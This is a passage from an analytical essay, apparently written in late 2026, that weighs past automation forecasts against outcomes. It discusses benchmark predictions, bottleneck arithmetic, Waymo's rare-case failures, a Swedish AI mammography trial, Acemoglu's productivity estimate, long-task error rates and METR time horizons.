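| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
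| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem, 2025 | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for MATH and the Olympiad were both far too low. But the two errors are not independent, because the same advances in LLMs produced both. Timing also exaggerated the MATH error. The 50.3 per cent result came out on the day the forecast fell due. Until then the record had been about 7 per cent, so a day earlier the forecast would have looked too high.

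Forecasters also learned. In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecast of the MATH score for June 2023. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the actual score, 69.6 per cent, was slightly below what he had expected. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey, half of whom expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, were nearly right on most benchmarks. They overestimated public concern about AI and underestimated AI companies' revenue by nearly half.

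The tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. The typical forecaster did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. One of the best forecasts of recent years was a joke that extended a trend in the same way. In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy noted that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they would overtake people at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that mathematicians laughed because there were only two data points, and calls the estimate conservative now. AI scored 28 points out of 42 at the Olympiad in 2024 and 35 in 2025,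 and according to *Hurtling through 2026*, several systems scored all 42 this July.

Recent forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted, and later raised the estimate to 75 per cent. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped* (Todd, 2026) compared many forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little. The leaders of AI companies had expected slightly too much, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

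### When forecasters change their minds

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has since shortened its forecasts twice in a year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, the most optimistic of them had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

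Their main reason for the new date is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounts for most of the increase. The new date is based on that estimate, so counting both as evidence about AI would count the same evidence twice. The changed forecast also cannot be scored as a success or a failure before the end of 2027.

### Choosing the past cases

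Whether forecasters usually overestimate automation depends on which forecasts we compare. The record for all labour-saving technology, which includes Etzler's and Keynes's forecasts, suggests that people expect too much too soon, especially about how far work will shrink. Among the collected forecasts of human-level AI, the earliest were clearly too optimistic, but about half of the whole collection predict dates that haven't arrived yet. Among forecasts of AI benchmark results made since 2020, most of those that were wrong were too low.

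The broad class contains many cases, but most concern machines quite unlike an LLM. The recent class concerns more relevant machines, but it covers only a few years, during which companies increased their spending enormously, and most of its questions are about benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody can check a forecaster's accuracy on AGI directly, only on nearer-term questions. A good record on those may not carry over to AGI. In the 2022 tournament, the most accurate forecasters on short-term questions held no distinctive view of the long-term risks.

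Rodney Brooks favours Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It fits Etzler's fast trains, which came long after his deadline, and the early promises of machine translation. But it doesn't define how long either run is, so sceptics and optimists can always call the present whichever run suits their case. It also doesn't fit the MATH forecast, which was too low after less than a year.

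The choice of past cases matters less as direct evidence accumulates. Suppose three people use different reference classes to estimate the chance that LLMs will master a certain task within two years, and they get 10, 30 and 60 per cent. They then see a test result that is three times as likely if the models will master the task as if they won't. By Bayes' theorem, their estimates become 25, 56 and 82 per cent, so they still disagree. If the result is instead fifty times as likely, their estimates become 85, 96 and 99 per cent, and their starting points hardly matter.

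There is now a great deal of this strong kind of evidence about what LLMs can do. Etzler's error about the tides does not make a machine-checked proof any less valid. History is a good reason to allow a wide margin on both sides of a predicted date. It is most useful for judging how much of a job will disappear and whether people will work less, because tests of the models do not measure either. The older record is fairly consistent on those two questions, since machines often took over most of a task without taking over most of the job.

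## Why can the last part of a job take most of the effort?

The simplest reason is that tasks differ in length, and a count of tasks hides the difference. Machines tend to learn short tasks first. Take a job made up of 100 tasks:

| Number of tasks | Hours each | Total hours | Share of the hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 80 | 11% |
| 15 | 10 | 150 | 21% |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 68% |

A machine that handles the 80 short tasks does 80 per cent of the tasks but only 11 per cent of the 730 hours of work. If it also learns the 15 medium tasks, a forecaster can truthfully report that it does 95 per cent of the tasks. People still have 500 hours of work to do, so the machine saves 32 per cent of the time.

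Benchmarks count tasks too, and their makers don't choose tasks in proportion to the hours people work. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas, 2026) describes a study by Zora Wang and colleagues, who matched 43 benchmarks for AI agents to American occupations. Computing and mathematical jobs dominate the benchmarks but make up only 7.6 per cent of employment. Managers do 88 per cent of their work digitally, yet management gets 1.4 per cent of the coverage. Scores on these benchmarks could rise a lot without much change in most people's working hours.

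A count of tasks can also make automation look smaller than it is. Software that did only the five longest tasks in the table would automate 5 per cent of the tasks but save 68 per cent of the hours. Long tasks may also be automated soon. If the length of task that AI can complete grows tenfold a year, as some recent estimates suggest, a model that manages one-hour tasks now will manage ten-hour tasks in a year and hundred-hour tasks in two. That would remove 21 per cent of the hours in the first year and 68 per cent in the second. This calculation is generous to AI, because a time horizon is the task length at which a model has only a 50 per cent chance of success, and long tasks give errors more chances to multiply. Still, most of the hours may be left for people until shortly before AI can do nearly everything.

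### Bottlenecks

A machine can also do part of a job almost instantly and still leave the whole job slow. Call the time the job takes at present 1. Let *s* be the share of that time that the machine affects, and *k* the number of times faster it makes that share. The affected part now takes *s/k*, and the rest still takes 1 − *s*. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the overall speed-up:

*speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)*

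| How much faster the affected part gets | Speed-up if it was half the job (s = 0.5) | Speed-up if it was nine-tenths (s = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 9.2 |
| No limit | 2 | 10 |

Computer designers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers with many processors in 1967. The bottom row is Fred Brooks's calculation about programming tools, where the affected part takes no time.

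In the middle column, nearly all the benefit comes early. A tool that makes half the job ten times faster gives an overall speed-up of 1.8, and making that half a hundred times faster adds very little. Extending the tool to more of the job would help more. Covering the first 90 per cent of the job raises the upper limit on the speed-up tenfold, from 1 to 10, and covering the next 9 per cent raises it tenfold again, to 100. A forecaster who extrapolates from the modest gains of partial automation could therefore badly underestimate the effect of automating the rest.

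The usual reply to the bottleneck argument is that the remaining work can shrink too. Consider a programmer who spends 20 hours a week writing code and 20 on reviews, meetings and coordination. An AI tool that makes the writing ten times faster cuts the week's work from 40 hours to 22, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If the team then uses AI for a first round of review and drops half its meetings, the other 20 hours might fall to 10, which would bring the total to 12 hours and the speed-up to 3.3 times. That reduction isn't guaranteed. Imas warns that tasks without AI help may take longer if a firm doesn't adapt its procedures to what the models produce. If checking the extra code adds five hours to the original 20, the week comes to 27 hours and the speed-up is only 1.5 times.

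It also matters whether the remaining time is work or waiting. A programmer who waits two days for a colleague's approval can do other work in the meantime, so the wait delays that piece of software but needn't reduce how much the programmer produces in a year.

### Rare cases: driverless cars

Some work, such as driving, is difficult because of rare situations. Four forecasts about driverless cars, made between 2015 and 2019, all failed. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's driverless-car project, said his 11-year-old son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and his team was committed to making sure he didn't get one. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021, and Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer expected driverless cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more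 than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

Cars could already keep to a lane and stop at a red light when these people spoke. But human drivers do that too, and they seldom crash badly. In the cities where Waymo, the successor to Google's project, runs driverless taxis, human drivers on ordinary streets have a crash causing serious injury or death about 0.21 times per million miles, or once in nearly five million. A car that had such a crash every 100,000 miles would be almost fifty times as dangerous, although a passenger could ride in it for years without noticing anything wrong.

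Such rare failures also take a long time to measure. If a car has serious crashes at the human rate of 0.21 per million miles, its chance of driving *n* million miles without one is *e* to the power −0.21*n*. That chance falls to 5 per cent at about 14 million miles, so a car must go about that far without a serious crash before its developer can be 95 per cent confident that it is safer than people. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million driverless miles. That was encouraging, but a million miles was far too few to show how often the cars would injure someone badly.

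Most of the situations in which Waymo's cars have recently failed are ones that people handle without much thought. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, and that Waymo had earlier issued recalls over flooded roads and stopped school buses. According to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, the company also had to take cars off the road during a blackout in San Francisco because they couldn't handle the loss of traffic signals. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, says the construction-zone failures happened because the software sometimes did not recognise the zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard. A conflict between priorities is hard to fix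 by adding a rule, because the new rule may conflict with the old ones.

As a fleet grows, it encounters rare problems more often. Waymo says its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. At that rate, a fault that appears once in 100,000 passes will appear about every ten days.

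Waymo has dealt with some of these situations by avoiding them. When it recalled about 3,800 cars over flooding, it had no finished remedy, so it restricted where and when they drove (Quartz, 2026). It also kept its cars off freeways from May until the end of July 2026. Remote staff still help with part of the driving. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) finds from the state regulator's data that they helped about four times per 100 rides in the third quarter of 2026.

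Within these limits, the service has become large and, on the evidence so far, safe. In September it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought it to 14 cities (Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). A month later Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles in five areas (Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58.

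The company makes this comparison itself, but it uses crash reports it is legally required to file, and it adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. A more important limit is that the human figures exclude freeways, where the construction-zone failures happened. The record is therefore strong evidence about city streets but much weaker evidence about freeways.

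Driverless cars seem to be arriving late. Waymo's total distance rose from one million miles to 271 million in less than three and a half years, and its cars returned to freeways about two months after leaving them. But the forecasts of the 2010s were badly wrong about when driverless cars would arrive. They were also wrong about how widely the cars would work, since Waymo's operate only in areas the company has chosen and prepared.

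Waymo's growth has slowed, though. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that weekly rides had risen from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and suggested they would more than likely reach a million by early 2026. In May 2026 Waymo was still planning to reach a million by the end of the year, according to SFist (2026). In California, weekly rides had grown by 50 per cent in a year, to about 357,000 in September by Hubbard's count. Across the company, they had grown about fivefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

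The number of rides is a poor measure of how well the cars drive, because it also depends on customers, permits and the size of the fleet. The rate at which they stop for remote help is a better measure, and it stayed at 4.9 stops per thousand miles in both the second and third quarters. Several years at that rate would suggest a plateau, but two quarters are too few to establish one. Over the same period, collisions of any kind fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters on record.

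Rare cases hold a machine back this much only when mistakes do serious harm and nobody can catch them in time. A driverless car that makes a mistake on a flooded road can't try again. A program that sorts holiday photographs, by contrast, can misfile one in a hundred without much harm. A proof assistant rejects a faulty proof before anyone relies on it, so a model that usually fails can try again.

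### The visible task and the job: radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Radiologists interpret X-rays and other scans, and Hinton thought it obvious that neural networks would be better at this than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

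Image-reading software did become very useful. The best evidence is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening that Imas summarises. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software rated the risk in each mammogram, and a second radiologist usually read only the high-risk ones.

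| | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 93 | 82 |

The radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with no more false alarms. The fall from 93 to 82 could be due to chance. Each group had about 53,000 women, and at least one radiologist read every image, so even a perfect program could have cut the readings by only about 52 per cent. Because a radiologist was always involved, the trial does not show how the software would perform alone. It also took place in only one country, with experienced radiologists.

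Hinton's advice about training, however, depended on how much of a radiologist's job is reading images. Radiologists also choose which scan a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors, carry out biopsies and teach. In a 2025 article in the magazine *Works in Progress*, Deena Mousa cited a study of three hospitals where radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. By the bottleneck formula, software that read every image instantly would make these radiologists at most 1.6 times as productive.

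Demand for radiologists did not fall either. Mousa reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in radiology in 2025, and that average pay had reached $520,000, 48 per cent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over the same decade, so pay rose by a little under a tenth in real terms. Hospitals were also ordering more scans, much as buyers once wanted more cloth from the weavers. A student who ignored Hinton and began medical school in 2016 would have been finishing training at about this time, when hospitals were struggling to fill vacancies.

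Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair defence of what he said about the machines, but his advice on training was still bad, because people decide whether to train for a job or fund training places by looking at the whole job.

Sometimes the visible task is most of the job. Telephone operators spent most of their day connecting calls, and most of their jobs disappeared when automatic exchanges could do it. The other tasks may also remain only because a rule requires them. If Swedish health authorities decided that low-risk mammograms needed no radiologist, the saving could rise well above 52 per cent with no change in the software. Whether they should is a medical question that MASAI did not test.

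### Work without a clear result to learn from

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu gives a more general reason why early successes may not carry over to the remaining tasks. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025, first circulated in 2024), he distinguishes tasks that are easy to learn from tasks that are hard to learn. An easy-to-learn task has an objective measure of success, and the learner can see which actions lead to success. In a hard-to-learn task, the right action depends on many details of the situation, and there is no objective measure of success.

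Boiling an egg is easy to learn in this sense because the cook can open the egg and see whether it is done. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard to learn because the answer depends on the patient's history, work and home. The cough may also clear up whatever the doctor prescribes, and the doctor may never find out whether the diagnosis was right.

The distinction lowers a forecast that is already small. Acemoglu estimates the effect of AI on total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The calculation multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the average cost saving on that work:

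1. About 20 per cent of work, by value, consists of tasks that AI could help with.
2. Firms could profitably automate about 23 per cent of this within ten years, which comes to 4.6 per cent of all work.
3. Experiments suggest that AI cuts labour costs on such tasks by somewhat under a third. Labour is only about half of total costs, so the overall saving is a little under 15 per cent.
4. A saving of that size on 4.6 per cent of the work raises productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over the whole ten years.

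The experiments in the third step mostly tested easy-to-learn tasks, such as routine writing. Acemoglu expects AI to save less on hard tasks, so he lowers the total from 0.66 per cent to less than 0.53 per cent. For example, if AI saves only a quarter as much on hard tasks, and these make up 27 per cent of the affected work, the average saving is 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25, or about 80 per cent of the original figure. That would reduce the total to about 0.53 per cent.

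Two experiments that Imas reviews fit the distinction well. Customer-support agents at a software company resolved 14 to 15 per cent more problems per hour with an AI assistant, and the company could soon see whether a problem was resolved. In Kenya, 640 small-business owners took part in a five-month trial of a GPT-4 assistant that gave business advice. On average, it had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15 per cent, while weaker ones did 8 to 10 per cent worse. Good business advice depends heavily on the particular shop and its owner, and an owner can't tell from a bad month which piece of advice was wrong. But the models in both experiments are several generations old, so the results are better evidence for the distinction than for any particular figure for the years ahead.

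The most damaging of several good objections to Acemoglu's forecast is that it holds the 4.6 per cent fixed for ten years while the models keep improving. That figure rests on estimates from 2023 and early 2024 of what AI could do and what firms could profitably automate. If firms could profitably automate all of the 20 per cent, the same arithmetic would give a gain of 2.9 per cent. If AI affected half of all work and saved 30 per cent of its cost, the gain would be 15 per cent. The argument about hard-to-learn tasks matters little to the total, since rejecting it completely still gives a gain of only 0.66 per cent.

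Critics also object because the calculation leaves out new tasks and products, as well as improvements to work that machines already do, such as detecting card fraud. Acemoglu points out that some new tasks may be harmful, such as designing systems to manipulate people online, but that doesn't justify counting the useful ones as zero.

The largest omission is research, which Acemoglu left out because he thought AI was unlikely to bring large-scale scientific advances within ten years. Baily, Byrne and colleagues argue that generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) is also a new way of making inventions, though they expect firms to take a long time to absorb it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, describes AI as already speeding up research and gives the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem,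 a famous open question about fluid flow, as one example. Advances in mathematics take time to affect what factories and offices produce, but Acemoglu's reason for leaving research out no longer holds.

The distinction between easy and hard tasks still holds despite these objections, but the boundary can move, sometimes because people create a measure that was missing. A radiologist who misses a tumour on a mammogram gets no immediate sign of the mistake, but the MASAI researchers followed the women until their next screening and counted the cancers that appeared in between. Developers could train software on such records. People also have trouble learning without feedback, so a machine that learns a hard task poorly may still do it as well as they do.

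### What the productivity figures show

If AI had already removed a large part of the economy's work, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. In the United States, it rose by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives 3.6 per cent, but that is one quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate. Such rates are volatile, and ranged from 0.8 to 5.2 per cent over the previous four quarters.

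Longer periods are more informative. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports average productivity growth of 2.1 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent from 2007 to 2019. This improvement only brings growth back to its average since 1947.

Economists disagree about whether AI has anything to do with the improvement. Jason Furman had been sceptical, but early in 2026 he came to think that AI may be contributing. Imas reports that upward revisions to the figures and a growing number of studies of individual businesses persuaded him. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the effect is small so far and that the improvement mostly began before generative AI spread. They note that most firms use it lightly or not at all.

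*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, tests the claim industry by industry. If AI were responsible, the industries that use it most should have gained most, but none of the paper's six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries' productivity accelerated through 2024. Its rival explanation is that many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and later let their numbers shrink, which raises output per hour without any new technology. Growth in hours did later slow most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers. The industry figures are better evidence than the national average, but they stop in 2024, before AI agents came into wide use.

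Weak employment and productivity figures don't show that AI has stalled on the hard part of the work either. A survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, which Imas also cites, found that about 70 per cent of firms used AI, yet over 80 per cent reported no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years. Bottlenecks, light use or too little training could each explain that. Measured productivity may even fall at first when a firm adopts a new technology seriously, because employees spend time reorganising work and learning new methods, which the statistics don't count as output.

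The national figures are also too coarse to test Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.66 per cent gain over ten years, which is less than 0.07 of a percentage point a year. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its annualised growth rate for a single quarter by half a percentage point, over seven times as much. The figures so far count against forecasts of a huge boom by now, but they would look much the same whether Acemoglu's estimate was right or several times too low.

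## When language models improve on easy tasks, do they improve on hard ones?

National productivity figures are too coarse to show whether LLMs are getting better at the hard part of people's work, so the evidence has to come from testing the models. In 2023 and again in 2025, researchers found that models that did well on small problems failed almost completely on larger ones of the same kind. Both results seemed to show that LLMs would stall on the hard part of the work, but both look like weaker evidence now than when they were published.

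### Multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to multiply whole numbers. It was right 59 per cent of the time when both numbers had three digits, and 4 per cent when both had four. The researchers also trained an older model, GPT-3, on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed the intermediate steps.

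One explanation they offered is that a model learns shortcuts instead of the general method. The last digit of 347 × 862 must be 4, because 7 × 2 is 14, and the first digits of the two numbers give the rough size of the answer. A model can therefore get the first and last digits of the answer right without doing the multiplication, but no shortcut gives the middle digits, which depend on all the carrying.

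The other explanation is that a mistake in an early step spoils the later ones, but this accounts for only part of the fall. Long multiplication takes nine single-digit products for two three-digit numbers and 16 for two four-digit numbers, and the additions grow roughly in proportion. If GPT-4 had made mistakes at the same rate per step on both, its accuracy would have fallen from 59 per cent on the three-digit problems to about 39 per cent on the four-digit ones. It scored 4 per cent, so it probably had no method that worked at every size.

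Multiplication is no longer an obstacle. An LLM that can run code can multiply two long numbers exactly with a single line. In 2024 Yuntian Deng, Stuart Shieber and Yejin Choi (who had also worked on the 2023 study) trained GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, to multiply nine-digit numbers without code or written working, with up to 99 per cent accuracy. The model first practised with the working written out, and the researchers then removed it a little at a time. The experiment shows that this type of neural network can learn to multiply large numbers, but it doesn't overturn the finding that models fail at sizes they have never seen, because the model had practised on nine-digit numbers.

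*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. One of its four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum. Eight disks need 255 moves and fifteen need 32,767.

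The models' accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four puzzles once the puzzles were large enough. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to fall sharply at about eight disks. Telling the models how to solve the puzzle didn't help. As the models approached the point of failure, they began to write less, although they were well below their length limit.

Critics soon found problems with the experiment. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that several models did very well with fifteen disks when asked to write a short program that prints the moves, rather than to list the moves themselves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the puzzles had no solution, so no answer could have scored as correct. In the river-crossing puzzle, a boat that holds three people cannot get six or more pairs across under the rules.

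Including unsolvable puzzles was a plain error, but the program is a weaker objection. It shows that the models could reproduce the method, which is in many textbooks, but the Apple team was testing whether they could carry it out. The models also didn't simply run out of room. If each move takes ten tokens (words or pieces of words), eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, and the limit was 64,000.

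Much of the apparent collapse may come from how quickly the number of moves grows as disks are added. A model that gets 99.9 per cent of its moves right will solve the puzzle 77 per cent of the time with eight disks, 36 per cent with ten and 2 per cent with twelve. Its accuracy on each move stays the same, but its success rate appears to collapse when plotted against the number of disks. This doesn't explain why the models wrote less on the largest puzzles, which remains the most interesting of the Apple findings.

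A model that makes occasional mistakes can still finish a very long task if something catches those mistakes. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used LLMs to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. They supplied the rule for choosing moves, asked for one move at a time, and repeated each request until one answer led the others by a set margin.

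### How errors multiply

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a task would take a person. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, because it has to get through two one-hour stretches in a row. Its chance of completing a 24-hour task is one half to the 24th power, or about one in 17 million.

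This rule fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve and needed one fewer adjustable number. It predicts that an agent will succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks about a third as long as its time horizon, but 99 per cent of the time only on tasks about a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had then tested, had a horizon of 59 minutes. The rule predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15.

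If long tasks are just strings of short ones with a constant failure rate, any one model will do worse on long tasks than on short ones. But once models complete nearly all the easy tasks, small further gains on those produce very large gains on hard ones. To complete half of all 24-hour tasks, an agent must complete 97.2 per cent of one-hour tasks. Raising that to 98.6 per cent doubles its time horizon to 48 hours. Somebody who watched only the one-hour tasks would think that progress had nearly stopped.

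Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. A new analysis had fitted curves in which the failure rate could change during a task, and for every model the rate seemed to fall. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts this. On these curves, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

*chance of success = 2 to the power −(t/h)ᵏ*

where *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets the shape. A *k* of 1 is the constant rate, and a lower *k* means that an agent which has survived so far becomes less likely to fail. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With a time horizon of one hour, the three values give these chances:

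| | 6 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (*k* = 1) | 93% | 50% | 25% | 0.000006% |
| Typical AI agent (*k* = 0.6) | 84% | 50% | 35% | 1% |
| People (*k* = 0.37) | 74% | 50% | 41% | 11% |

So if a person and an AI agent have the same time horizon, the person does better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. People may be better at noticing and fixing their earlier mistakes, though Ord also suggested that the human curve might look flatter because it combines results from people of different ability.

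The same doubt applies to the AI curves, because they combine tasks of different difficulty. If an agent's chance of success halves every 15 minutes on half of all tasks and every 16 hours on the other half, it completes about 51 per cent of one-hour tasks overall, 46 per cent of two-hour tasks and 18 per cent of 24-hour tasks. Its failure rate appears to fall during a task, although it is constant within each one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's cannot show whether the failure rate falls, stays constant or rises during a task, however accurate the measurements.

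Repeated attempts at the same task provide better evidence. METR runs each agent six times on each task. If an agent had an even chance on every two-hour task, it would succeed in all six runs on only about one task in 64. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. Most of its failures therefore came from tasks it could not do rather than from chance. Zhao analysed METR's repeated runs and found no support for a falling failure rate, though this result depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with these data.

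A more direct method is to lengthen a task and change nothing else. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this in over 10,000 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell by a roughly constant proportion with each added step, as Ord first proposed. The other eight showed a threshold or cliff instead, with strong models almost always succeeding until the task reached a critical length. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model.

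Models fail at long tasks partly because errors multiply. Longer tasks are also more likely to contain something the model cannot do at all, and making fewer slips on easy tasks will not help with that.

### From one hour to 27

METR's measurements show how fast both problems have receded in software.

| Reported | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes |
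| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models, on new tasks | up to 27 hours |

In their November report, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

METR measures how long the tasks take people by paying skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them as quickly as they can, then averaging the successful times. These professionals are new to the project. An employee who already knew the code would often be quicker, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to less than two hours of that employee's work.

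By early 2026, METR's test had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do, as METR (2026) acknowledged. METR later warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers, so it is more trustworthy but not strictly comparable with the earlier estimates.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A consistent error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could also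 affect the doubling time.

The same proportional increase in task length can also add more difficulty in one part of the range than in another. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This would make some of the early growth in time horizons less impressive than it looked, and the recent growth more impressive, because it continued at the same pace through the harder part of the range.

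Ajeya Cotra's forecasts illustrate how hard the trend was to predict (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In January she forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of roughly 15 to 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too low. If METR's new tasks are comparable with the old ones, November's 27-hour horizon is close to her original forecast.

A time horizon also doesn't show that a model can do tasks of that length reliably. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 per cent ones. It also found that agents struggled in messy settings, where they get no feedback on whether they are on the right track or have to seek out information. METR's tasks are mostly tidy. In later work by METR, agents scored substantially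 lower when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test did.

The gap is even wider inside AI companies. Naam's ratios imply that, on OpenAI's internal work, its models reached 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and that Google's figure was about nine minutes. Some of that work may have been impossible for anyone, which would lower the figures unfairly, but few employers can be sure that every task they assign is possible. The time horizon is good evidence that models are improving at long, well-defined software tasks, but it is much less useful for estimating how many hours of a programmer's week they could take over.

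### Six thousand ordinary tasks

Most work is not software, so a wider test is valuable. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, started from the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each occupation. They kept 6,648 tasks that involve text and wrote one or two realistic examples of each, 12,078 in all. Five models from a pool of 41 attempted each example, and people with experience of the work gave the answers over 60,000 ratings. A rating of 7 or more out of 9 meant a manager would accept the answer without editing.

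The models reached that level 60 per cent of the time. They did at least as well as an average worker in 49.7 per cent of cases and better in 27 per cent.

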